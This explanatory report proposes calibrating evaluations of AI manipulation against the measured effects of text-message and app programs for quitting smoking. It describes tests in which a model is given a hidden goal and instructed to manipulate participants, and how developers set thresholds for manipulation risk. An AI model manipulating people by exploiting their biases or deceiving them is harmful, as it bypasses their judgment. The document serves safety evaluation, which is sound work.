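# Using the measured effects of digital behavior-change programs to calibrate evaluations of AI manipulation

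## What behavior-change trials and manipulation evaluations measure

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could lead to severe harm. Many of these tests concern weapons or hacking, and some concern manipulation, which means changing what people believe and do by getting around their judgment. In a manipulation test, volunteers talk with a model instructed to push them toward one option, and researchers count how many then act on it. If some volunteers act who would not have otherwise, the company must decide whether the difference is large enough to be dangerous. The published definitions that guide this decision include no numerical threshold.

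Medicine and public health have measured automated influence for longer. For about two decades, researchers have sent text messages to people who want to stop smoking and given reminder apps to patients who forget their tablets, then checked what they did, often months later. One proposal is to use these measurements of real behavior to calibrate evaluations of AI manipulation. Whether that could work depends first on what each kind of study measures.

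### Trials, programs and evaluations

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, treat the groups differently and compare the results. Random assignment means the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Suppose a computer randomly assigns 1,000 smokers who want to quit, 500 to receive supportive text messages and 500 to receive a leaflet. Six months later, 50 people in the text-message group and 30 in the leaflet group have stopped smoking. About 30 of the 50 would probably have quit with the leaflet, so the messages raised the quit rate by 4 percentage points, from 6% to 10%.

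An intervention's effect size is the difference it makes compared with a stated alternative, called the comparator. The choice of comparator can greatly change the effect size. The same messages would probably look more effective compared with no help than with the leaflet, and they might look useless compared with a good telephone counselor.

A digital behavior-change program is an automated program, delivered by text message, app, website or chatbot, that tries to change what a person does. For example, a smoker enters a quit date, and software sends her several messages a day around that date and fewer as the weeks pass. Other programs set a daily step goal or remind patients to take medication. The more demanding trials measure sustained change, meaning change still present at a stated time after it began, usually six months or more.

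A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a large example for manipulation. It reports nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over a set of information cards. Afterward, participants gave a final opinion and were asked, in two separate tasks, to commit to an action in principle and to commit money.

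Like the model, the cards favored one option, so the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, rather than its effect compared with receiving nothing. A 4-point shift in this study would therefore indicate a stronger effect than a 4-point shift in a trial whose control group received nothing.

An evaluation built this way is a randomized trial. Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned participants to the cards or to one of two versions of the conversation. Trials of health programs also randomize participants, which makes a comparison possible. But a health program runs for weeks or months before researchers ask people what they did in their own lives, while the AI study records a choice at the end of a single session.

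### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbors

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behavior. Manipulation is the subset that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In rational persuasion, the persuader offers evidence, is open about their aim, and succeeds only if the case holds up when the person examines it. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly removes options. Nudging leaves the options in place but changes how they are presented.

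Suppose a chatbot's operator wants a customer to buy a particular investment fund. If the chatbot states the fund's fees and past returns and discloses who operates the chatbot, that is rational persuasion. If it exploits her fear of being left behind until she stops comparing fees, that is manipulation, and if it invents a return, that is also deception. Freezing her account until she buys would be coercion, and preselecting the fund on a form would be a nudge.

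By these definitions, the health programs mostly persuade and nudge. A smoker who signs up knows who is sending the messages and shares their aim. The customer in the example has no such agreement with the operator. Much of the doubt about the comparison comes from this difference.

Manipulation differs from persuasion in its methods, so counting changed actions cannot distinguish the two. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure two things separately. One is propensity, the model's tendency to use manipulative tactics, which they measure by how often such tactics appear in its messages. They test this under two conditions, giving the model a hidden goal in both. In the first, they also explicitly instruct it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, they instruct it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

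The other measure, efficacy, is how much participants' beliefs and actions change compared with those of people who saw the cards. A model could constantly try to manipulate people without changing their beliefs or actions, or it could change many people's with accurate facts. Neither measure can substitute for the other, because the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict efficacy in the Gemini studies.

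Akbulut and colleagues call this second measure persuasive efficacy rather than "manipulative efficacy", because a participant who changed course may have responded to fair arguments, unfair ones or both. The efficacy figure from a manipulation test is therefore more like the result of a stop-smoking trial than the word "manipulation" suggests, since both count people who changed, whatever changed them. Health trials can thus help grade how much a model influences people. They can't help grade its propensity to manipulate, which matters separately if, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, a manipulative attempt wrongs its target even when it fails.

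Researchers may not cause volunteers real harm, so the studies used low-stakes choices, such as committing a small amount of money, as an indicator of higher-stakes ones. Applying the efficacy figure to ruinous decisions outside the experiment therefore requires judgment.

### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google added manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for it, meaning a level of ability at which a model, without extra safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The wording below comes from version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 17, 2026.

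Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must come from people's interactions with the model, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google warns that the level is exploratory and may change substantially.

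The definition does not quantify "substantially" by specifying what share of people must change, by how much, or for how long. The neighboring level for cyberattacks, which requires "sufficient uplift" to attackers, is no more exact. Google does explain in a footnote that "additional" harm means harm relative to a baseline without generative AI. Text-message programs that used prewritten messages fall within that baseline, so their results are evidence about part of it, although only the part intended to help people.

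An effect can be small per person and still meet the "severe scale" part of Google's definition, but it is unclear whether such an effect meets the "substantially" part. If a model talks with 50 million people and moves 1% of them to act, it has moved 500,000 people, though an experiment with a few hundred volunteers might not detect a 1% shift. Akbulut and colleagues similarly note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society.

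Google also sets alert thresholds, which are results below the critical level that trigger closer review. An alert threshold should flag that a model may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consults internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. A model that has reached the critical level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, before Google releases it to the public.

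The company describes this procedure but gives no value for the manipulation threshold. In April 2026 it also introduced "tracked capability levels", which catch significant but less extreme risks at a lower degree of ability. It has defined one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that could evade oversight, but none so far for manipulation.

Google can also change an alert threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, and reviewers judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the response plan may include updating the threshold. That is reasonable when the first value was a cautious guess. But without a published value or an outside reference point, people outside Google cannot tell whether an update corrects a poor estimate or weakens the safeguard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary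 on the April version, makes the broader complaint that the policy still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

### OpenAI and the European Union

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. The first version of the framework had listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The company planned to address persuasion instead through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

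That exclusion still applies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) lists the tracked categories as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but its stated reasons concerned cyber capabilities, monitoring and alignment.

OpenAI nonetheless returned to manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets out tiers of increasing capability, with examples, for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit such risks better than testing models beforehand.

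The same document does give figures for severe harm, which it defines to include materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. OpenAI does not connect these amounts of damage to the share of people a model would have to influence, and the harm from an influence campaign spread over months may not come from a single incident.

The European requirement is a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the EU's AI Act. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act, for example, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Such a definition puts much more weight on the size of the effect than on failed attempts, which should make a yardstick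 more useful. However, "significant harm", like "substantially", does not specify a number.

### The calibration proposal

The proposal is to use the measured effects of digital behavior-change programs as the benchmark for efficacy. An evaluator would choose a set of past trials that recorded what people did, called the reference class, put their results and the AI test's result on one scale, and see where the AI result falls. A model whose effect was near the middle of the reference class would be about as influential as an ordinary text-message program, while one whose effect was larger than nearly all of the others would cross the alert threshold and be reviewed more closely.

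Behavior-change trials are appealing partly because their measured effects are already available. The trials measured actions, often over months, and most were run by researchers with no stake in whether a particular AI model was released. An evaluator who fixed the reference class before running the test could not adjust it afterward to suit the result.

The main difficulty is that an effect size measures how much influence a program had, not how dangerous that influence is. A rise of 4 percentage points in the share of smokers who quit is a public-health success, but the same rise in the share of people who send their savings to a fraudster would be a disaster. Someone would still have to decide how much influence is tolerable in each setting and defend using trials with willing participants to judge influence over people who never agreed to it.

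An evaluator can compare a model with past programs without accepting the stronger claim, sometimes made alongside the proposal, that the trials show an upper limit on how far automated messages can change behavior.

No developer, regulator or standards body appears to have adopted the proposal, though existing policies would allow it. Google allows its alert thresholds to draw on sources beyond evaluation results and expert assessments, and OpenAI includes external research and literature reviews in its risk assessments. Neither company mentions trials of health behavior when describing these inputs.

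## Putting effects on one scale

To compare an AI model's effect with those of past programs, an evaluator needs every result in the same unit, but researchers use at least four. Smoking trials often report quit rates and a risk ratio. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios for the Gemini studies. *Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity* (Zeng, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses a standardized mean difference for exercise programs. The same effect can look large in one unit and modest in another, so the choice of unit can determine whether a model seems alarming.

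### The four measures

Let p₁ be the share of the treated group who act, and p₀ the share of the comparison group who act. Here p₀ is the baseline rate, meaning how many people act under the alternative, rather than how many acted before the trial began. Three measures suit outcomes with only two possibilities, such as quitting or not quitting:

- Risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

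"Risk" here means probability, whether or not the event is welcome. Odds are the number of people who act divided by the number who don't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one person who acts for every four who don't. Probability and odds are close for rare events and far apart for common ones. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) give the example of a 95% risk, which equals odds of 19, in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook for reviewers at the medical-evidence organization Cochrane.

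*Effectiveness of a text-messaging-based smoking cessation intervention (“Happy Quit”) for smoking cessation* reports that in txt2stop, a large British trial of text messages for smokers, 10.7% of the text-message group had stopped smoking at six months, against 4.9% of the control group. The risk difference is 5.8 percentage points, the risk ratio about 2.2 and the odds ratio about 2.3.

The risk ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The txt2stop messages more than doubled the share of people who quit but reduced the share who kept smoking by only about 6%, from 95.1% to 89.3%. By contrast, counting smokers instead of quitters only reverses the sign of the risk difference and inverts the odds ratio.

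The fourth measure suits outcomes that vary by degree, such as daily steps:

- Standardized mean difference = (treated group's average − comparison group's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individuals differ from their group's average. If a program adds 1,000 steps a day and the standard deviation is 4,000 steps, the standardized difference is 0.25. If the people have more similar habits and the standard deviation is 2,000 steps, the same increase gives 0.5. Higgins and colleagues warn that the method assumes the spread differs between studies because they used different measuring scales, when the people in some studies may really vary more than in others.

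Versions of the measure differ in the standard deviation they use. Zeng and colleagues use Hedges' g, which pools the standard deviations of both groups. Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of people's changes in score, rather than of their final scores. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), another Cochrane chapter, advises against mixing the two because they describe different kinds of variation.

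### One odds ratio, different amounts of change

An odds ratio gives the number of people who changed only in combination with a baseline rate. The conversion is:

p₁ = (OR × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

For an odds ratio of 2, it gives these results:

| Baseline rate | Rate with the program | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points | 1.90 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 points | 1.67 |
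| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 1.33 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 1.05 |

Reading an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely" is nearly right when 5% of the comparison group act, but badly wrong when 50% do, since doubling would then mean that everybody acted. Higgins and colleagues describe this misreading as quite common in published work. If 66% of the comparison group already act, the risk ratio cannot exceed about 1.5, however strong the program, so large risk ratios are possible only for acts that few people would otherwise perform.

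Akbulut and colleagues publish the counts behind their odds ratios, so an evaluator can calculate the risk differences for the Gemini studies. If an AI experiment reports only an odds ratio, an evaluator can't tell whether the model swayed 4 or 17 people in every 100.

### Converting odds ratios to standardized differences

An evaluator who wants to compare quit rates with step counts needs a bridge between the two kinds of outcome. Deeks and colleagues give this one:

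Standardized mean difference = ln(OR) × √3/π

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and √3/π is about 0.551. An odds ratio of 2 has a logarithm of 0.693, so it becomes a standardized difference of about 0.38. Multiplying the standardized difference by 1.814 converts it back to ln(OR).

The formula assumes that a continuous score lies behind the yes-or-no outcome. For example, if researchers count people as "active" when they exercise for at least 150 minutes a week, the score is minutes of exercise and the cut-off is 150. The formula also assumes that the scores in each group follow a logistic distribution, a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, and that both groups have the same spread. Under these assumptions, the program shifts the whole curve sideways, and the odds ratio is the same at every cut-off.

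Real behavior may not fit these assumptions. Sending money to a stranger has no obvious underlying score, though one can imagine a hidden "willingness" that leads to action once it passes a threshold. If a program transforms a tenth of its users and leaves everyone else as they were, equal spread is also doubtful, and the shift is an average that describes almost nobody.

The choice between a normal and a logistic curve matters most for rare acts. Using normal curves and a baseline of 1%, Chen, Cohen and Chen found that odds ratios of 1.68, 3.47 and 6.71 corresponded to standardized differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The logistic formula gives 0.29, 0.69 and 1.05, which is 30% to 45% higher. Researchers also use different constants. *Deployment of personnel to military operations*, a review of soldiers' mental health, sets ln(OR) at 1.65 times the standardized difference, which turns an odds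 ratio of 2 into 0.42 instead of 0.38. The choice of constant is harmless for most purposes, but an error of a third or more at low baselines matters because the acts that worry an evaluator may well be rare.

### How the comparator changes the number

In the earlier example, text messages raised the quit rate from 6% with a leaflet to 10%. Suppose researchers also test the program against nothing and against a human counselor, with similar smokers:

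| Comparator | Quit rate in comparison group | Quit rate with the program | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 10% | +6 points | 2.67 |
| Leaflet | 6% | 10% | +4 points | 1.74 |
| Human counselor | 12% | 10% | −2 points | 0.81 |

A reader who saw only the effect sizes might conclude that one version of the program works well and another does harm.

Real trials show the same pattern. *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions* (Kraiss, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical model of 138 smoking trials to estimate how each type of program would have done against the same comparators. The model predicts that self-help programs, which people use without a counselor, would produce 1.33 times the quit rate of no support but 0.67 times the rate of individual counseling by a psychologist.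 It explained a little under half of the variation in quit rates.

Kraiss and colleagues also found that researchers tended to test stronger programs against stronger comparators. As a result, the average reported effects of self-help and psychologist counseling looked fairly similar, although counseling was much more effective when both were measured against the same comparator. A reference class built from published effects without adjusting for the comparator would be distorted in the same way.

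Labels such as "usual care" can cover very different amounts of support. In *Variability and effectiveness of comparator group interventions in smoking cessation trials*, Black, Eisma and colleagues (2020) counted the behavior-change techniques that comparison groups received, such as setting a goal or removing ashtrays and other cues. In groups labeled "usual care", the count ranged from 0 to 45. The predicted quit rate was 8% for comparison groups with the least support and 23% for those with the most, a difference of 15 percentage points, which is more than twice the effect of txt2stop.

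The choice of comparison group also affects results outside smoking. In *Effects of Stand-Alone Digital Lifestyle Interventions on Weight-Related Outcomes in Adults*, Lee and Park found a standardized difference of 0.24 for weight and other body measurements overall, but 0.58 when the comparison group was on a waiting list. A meta-analysis summarized in *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* found that text-message programs had significantly smaller effects against active comparators than against no treatment.

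An evaluator can sort past trials by comparator and use only those that resemble the AI experiment. The Gemini studies used information cards, so trials against leaflets or other written material would be a closer match than trials against no intervention. However, sorting leaves fewer trials in each group. *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health* sorts 34 pooled effects this way, and only nine come from comparisons with inactive controls.

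### Chance and real variation

Even a well-matched trial gives only an estimate, because a different random split of the same volunteers would have produced a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For a risk difference in a trial with n₁ and n₀ people in its two groups, the interval is approximately:

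(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

With 500 smokers in each group and quit rates of 10% and 6%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points. With 5,000 in each group, it narrows to between 2.9 and 5.1. For ratios, researchers calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio and then convert it back. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by a badly chosen comparator or by participants' misreporting.

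Results from several trials can also differ because the true effects differ, which statisticians call heterogeneity. It matters when researchers combine trials in a meta-analysis, a weighted average that gives more precise trials more weight. The usual measure, I², estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. *Effects of digital multimodal interventions on objectively measured physical activity* combined 12 studies of older adults and found 35 more minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity a week, with an interval of 20 to 49 minutes. Its I² was 14%, so chance explains most of the variation among their results. Deeks and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that values up to 40% may not matter and values above 75% indicate considerable heterogeneity.

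I² is a proportion, so it does not measure how far apart the true effects are. Very large trials have little sampling error, so I² can be high even if the effects differ by a fraction of a point.

Effects can also vary widely between trials even when the interval around their average is narrow. If half of 50 large trials have a true effect of zero and the other half have a true effect of 8 points, the average is 4 points and its interval runs from about 3 to 5, although no trial has a true effect in that range. An AI model with an effect of 7 points would look extraordinary compared with that interval, even though half the trials have a larger true effect. Evaluators therefore need both the average and the spread of effects, which a prediction interval estimates. They should also remember that publication bias may have removed some weak results.

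*Effectiveness of digital health interventions on blood pressure control*, a review of programs for patients in low- and middle-income countries, reports effects on physical activity on two different scales. Two studies with 276 people gave a standardized difference of 1.30, with an interval of 0.23 to 2.37. Four other studies, with 4,823 people, recorded activity as a yes-or-no outcome and gave an odds ratio of 1.53, with an interval of 0.75 to 3.12. That odds ratio converts to a standardized difference of about 0.23. An evaluator who relied on the two small studies would therefore estimate the usual effect to be more than five times as large as one who relied on the four larger studies. However, the intervals are so wide that the two results may not conflict.

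### The risk difference as a common scale

The risk difference is the best common scale for setting an alert threshold. It converts directly into a number of people without any assumption about hidden scores, and readers are less likely to misunderstand it than an odds ratio. It should always be stated with its baseline, as "from 6% to 10%" rather than just "4 points".

The risk difference doesn't show how large a change is relative to the baseline. Higgins and colleagues point out that a rise of 2 percentage points may be trivial from 58% to 60% but important from 1% to 3%, where the rate triples. For a dangerous act that hardly anyone commits unprompted, the tripling may be more worrying than the 2-point rise, which is one reason to consider the baseline as well.

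The risk difference also transfers poorly between settings. Ratios tend to be more consistent across trials, so Deeks and colleagues recommend combining trials as ratios and then converting the result to a risk difference at a stated baseline. The choice of scale can change how an AI model compares with a past program. Suppose the program raised quitting from 6% to 10%, an odds ratio of 1.74, and the model raises donations from 30% to 42%. In percentage points, the model's effect is three times as large (12 versus 4). But an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise a 30% baseline to almost 43%, so the model's effect is slightly smaller on the odds scale. Arithmetic alone cannot show which comparison is fairer, so an evaluator should report both.

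For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, a risk difference requires a cut-off, which discards detail. A standardized difference of 0.2 converts to an odds ratio of 1.44, which raises the share of people past the cut-off from 10% to 13.8% at one cut-off and from 50% to 59% at another. If every study measures step counts, it is better to leave the results in steps.

Whichever scale the evaluator uses, two effects are comparable only if the record for each includes the following:

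- The behavior, defined strictly enough to separate six months without a cigarette from one day without.
- The baseline rate, from the same trial and the same date as the treated group's rate.
- The comparator's actual content. The control group in txt2stop received texts unrelated to quitting, according to *Comparing the Efficacy of an Identical, Tailored Smoking Cessation Intervention*, which is not quite the same as receiving nothing.
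- The dose, in messages, minutes or weeks. Treated groups in the trials that Kraiss and colleagues analyzed received an average of about four hours of support, whereas a participant in the Gemini studies could finish after five exchanges.
- The time of measurement, and whether the clock started at the beginning or the end of the program.
- Whether the result comes from self-report or an objective record, and how researchers counted people they could not reach. Smoking researchers usually count them as smokers. The type of check matters too: in the model by Kraiss and colleagues, the odds of quitting were about a third lower in trials that tested for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, than in trials with less stringent chemical tests.

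## Sustained change: trials of quitting smoking

Smoking trials set an unusually demanding standard for success. In the strictest of them, a participant must go months without a cigarette and then pass a chemical test. If automated messages help more people meet this standard, evaluators can use the size of the increase as some evidence of how much lasting influence such messages can have over a habit that people find hard to break.

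### What counts as quitting

Continuous abstinence means not smoking from the quit date, or the end of a short grace period, until the follow-up. Point-prevalence abstinence means not smoking during a fixed period just before the follow-up, usually 7 or 30 days. Suppose a woman quits in January, starts smoking again in April, and stops on June 20. If researchers survey her on July 1, she counts as abstinent over the past 7 days, but not over the past 30 days and not continuously.

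A stricter definition of quitting lowers the quit rate in both groups, but it can widen or narrow the difference between them. *Lung cancer screening in Finland* includes a small trial of a quitting app in which 18.3% of the app group and 12.8% of the control group were not smoking after a year. Counting only people who had gone at least six months without smoking lowered the rates to 12.9% and 5.3%, so the difference grew from 5.5 to 7.6 percentage points. The control group got access to the app at six months, so the stricter count may have excluded people in that group who later quit with its help. Only 17 people met the stricter standard, too few to rule out chance.

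Researchers can rely on participants' reports that they have quit or check those reports with a test, commonly for carbon monoxide in the breath or cotinine in saliva. Carbon monoxide from a cigarette clears within about a day and cotinine within several days, so neither test can confirm six months of abstinence. "Verified continuous abstinence" therefore means that a person reported not smoking for months and then passed a test covering the last few days. The test can detect current smoking that a participant denies, but not smoking concealed from months earlier.

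Researchers usually count participants who never answer the follow-up survey as smokers, partly because people who have relapsed may be less willing to reply. This rule also keeps a program from looking successful just because participants who still smoke didn't reply. If 300 of 500 participants reply and 45 of them have quit, the quit rate is 15% among those who replied but 9% among everyone who started.

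Counting people who don't reply as smokers can also create a false effect when one group replies more often. Suppose 400 of 500 people in the text-message group reply, but only 300 of 500 in the control group, and 15% of those who reply in each group have quit. The rule then gives quit rates of 12% and 9%. If the people who didn't reply had quit at the same rate as those who did, the whole 3-point difference would be an error.

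Six months is the usual minimum for calling a change sustained. Di Palo, Di Spirito and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness and Adherence of Standalone Digital Tobacco Cessation Modalities*, cite an estimate that someone abstinent for six months has about a 50% chance of staying abstinent in later years. But *Comparing the Efficacy of an Identical, Tailored Smoking Cessation Intervention* describes a review of mobile phone programs in which 17 of 20 studies followed participants for less than six months after they quit.

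Comparing raw quit rates from trials that define quitting differently can be misleading. Di Palo and colleagues report a chemically verified continuous abstinence rate of 11.5% for apps at six months and a self-reported rate of 24.4% for text messages at 12 months, and they conclude that simpler tools work better over the longer period. But a continuous abstinence rate cannot rise over time within the same group, because anyone who smokes is permanently removed from the count. The higher rate at 12 months must come from different participants, different programs or the lack of a chemical test. Comparing each program with its own control group avoids most of this problem.

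### The txt2stop trial

The British txt2stop trial is the most informative single test of text messages for smokers, because it was large and used the strict outcome. *The cost-effectiveness of smoking cessation support delivered by mobile phone text messaging* describes how researchers randomly assigned 5,800 smokers aged 16 or older to the program or to a control group. The program sent about 250 texts with personalized advice and support, five a day for the first five weeks and three a week for the next 26. The control group received a text every two weeks about the importance of taking part in the trial and could use any other help with quitting.

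The researchers measured continuous abstinence at six months and verified it biochemically. The risk ratio of 2.2 given earlier has a 95% confidence interval of 1.80 to 2.68. The messages worked in all socioeconomic groups and among younger and older smokers.

*Comparing the Efficacy of an Identical, Tailored Smoking Cessation Intervention* reports lower rates, about 9% and 4%, when the analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group. The ratio is still about 2, but the difference falls from 5.8 to about 5 percentage points. With roughly 2,900 people in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.7 to 6.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

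The program ran for 31 weeks, so participants were still due to receive three texts a week when researchers measured the outcome at six months. The trial therefore shows that a change can last for months while messages continue, but not how much of it would remain after they stop. If half the abstainers in each group later relapsed, in line with the estimate that Di Palo and colleagues cite, the lasting difference would be closer to 3 points than 6.

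Smaller trials with chemical checks found similar differences. *Effectiveness of a text-messaging-based smoking cessation intervention (“Happy Quit”) for smoking cessation* describes an American trial in which 11.1% of the text-message group and 5.0% of the control group were abstinent. The trial used repeated point prevalence, so participants had to be abstinent at more than one survey, but not necessarily between them. The risk ratio was 2.22, almost the same as in txt2stop, but its interval was much wider, from 1.16 to 4.26.

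Happy Quit, a trial in China, tested two message schedules on daily smokers who were willing to try quitting within a month. The two program groups received three to five messages a day or three to five a week, while controls received one message a week unrelated to quitting. *Predictors of long-term abstinence in a randomized controlled trial of smoking cessation* reports verified continuous abstinence at 24 weeks for 61 of the 958 people in the program groups (6.4%) and eight of the 411 controls (1.9%). The program messages more than tripled the quit rate (a risk ratio of about 3.3) but produced fewer extra quitters per 100 people than txt2stop did.

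The English trial of MiQuit, a 12-week text program for pregnant smokers, is a closer match for the Gemini studies because both groups received a leaflet. *Large multi‐centre pilot randomized controlled trial* reports that 11 of 203 women who received the texts (5.4%) and four of 204 who did not (2.0%) had verified continuous abstinence from four weeks after random assignment until late pregnancy. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.93 to 9.35, so the texts may have had no effect or a very large one.

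### What the reviews add

A single large trial may have tested an unusually good program. A 2019 Cochrane review by Whittaker and colleagues combined the available trials of text messages and apps. According to Cochrane's summary, *Can programmes delivered by mobile phones help people to stop smoking?*, the review covers 26 trials with 33,849 participants, all followed for at least six months. The reviewers used the strictest measure of abstinence that each trial reported and counted dropouts as smokers. Analyzing only people with complete data did not substantially change the findings.

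The comparator made a large difference:

| Comparison | Trials | People | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts vs. minimal support | 13 | 14,133 | 1.54 (1.19–2.00) |
| Texts plus other support vs. the other support alone | 4 | 997 | 1.59 (1.09–2.33) |
| Texts vs. other support | 2 | 2,238 | 0.92 (0.61–1.40) |
| Frequent vs. less frequent texts | 3 | 12,985 | 1.00 (0.95–1.06) |
| Apps vs. minimal support or a simpler app | 5 | 3,079 | 1.00 (0.66–1.52) |

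*Smoking Cessation with Text Messaging and App-Based Interventions* (Salisbury-Afshar and Fitzgerald, 2020) used the review's raw data to calculate absolute differences. Compared with minimal support, texts helped 3 more people in every 100 to quit (interval 1 to 5). A ratio of 1.54 and a difference of 3 points imply that the quit rate rose from about 5.5% to 8.5%. When added to other support, texts helped 4 more in every 100 to quit (interval 1 to 10).

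The pooled difference is about half the size of txt2stop's, and results varied considerably between trials (I² was 71% for texts against minimal support). Some of the variation probably comes from the control groups, which received anything from health texts to advice from a clinician. *Text messaging support helps smokers quit*, a summary from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), notes that some control participants had substantial help that the trials did not clearly describe. That help may have made the programs look less effective than they were.

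A newer review, *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Text Messaging Interventions to Support Tobacco Cessation* (Puljević, Meciar and colleagues, 2025), combined seven trials that compared texts with usual care or with little or no help. It found a larger risk ratio of 1.87, with an interval of 1.52 to 2.29. At a baseline of 5%, that would raise the quit rate by 4.4 points, to 9.4%. The two reviews don't conflict, since 1.87 lies within Cochrane's interval.

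Of 40 trials in the same review, 30 found higher quit rates with texts, but only 10 of these results were statistically significant. Many trials were probably too small to detect a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points. With a baseline quit rate of 5%, a trial needs more than 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase to 8%. An evaluator who built a reference class only from the significant trials would overestimate the usual effect.

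Sending more texts did not help. Puljević and colleagues found three trials that tested this, and none showed a benefit. The Cochrane comparison of frequent and less frequent texts is especially informative because its interval is narrow. In text programs at least, the number of contacts is a poor guide to influence, and an AI system that contacts people more often will not necessarily change the behavior of more people.

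Effects also tend to shrink with time. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* describes an analysis by Spohr and colleagues in which text programs had larger effects in studies with three months of follow-up than in those with six. *Mobile Phone–Based Interventions for Smoking Cessation Among Young People* found that texts raised continuous abstinence among people aged 30 or under by about half compared with inactive controls (risk ratio 1.51). *Smoking cessation in adolescents and effective strategies* notes that this effect was still present at six months but had weakened.

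### Quitting vaping

Vaping trials show how much the baseline quit rate affects the result in percentage points. *Interventions for quitting vaping* (Butler, Lindson and colleagues, 2025), another Cochrane review, combined two American trials of a text-message program with 4,091 participants aged 13 to 24. After six months or more, 29 of every 100 people in the program had stopped vaping, compared with 22 of every 100 who received little or no support.

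This 7-point difference is larger than txt2stop's, but the risk ratio is smaller, at 1.32 (interval 1.19 to 1.47). The young vapers were more than four times as likely as txt2stop's smokers to quit without the program, so a smaller proportional increase added more quitters per 100 people. The outcome is also broader than verified continuous abstinence, so a direct comparison with txt2stop is unreliable.

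Butler and colleagues rate the evidence as low certainty because both trials tested the same program in similar people. Other text programs may do better or worse. *Exploration of Digital Interventions for Vaping Cessation* describes one automated program designed for this group, This Is Quitting, which tailors its messages to the user's age, quit date and brand of vape. It also sends messages written by peers and offers extra help when a user texts a keyword.

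The effect did not clearly extend to smoking, a closely related habit. Among participants who already smoked, 50 of every 100 in the program group and 49 of every 100 in the control group quit. These figures come from a single trial and are very uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that a program that can change one behavior can also change related ones.

### Apps

The evidence on apps has changed since 2019, though less than the main result of a new review suggests. The review, published by Chu and colleagues in January 2026, covered 31 trials with 12,802 participants. It found that people who used apps alone were 2.85 times as likely to stay continuously abstinent for six months as people who had little or no support, according to HealthDay's *Smartphone apps may boost smoking cessation* (2026). That risk ratio is larger than the one in either review of text messages.

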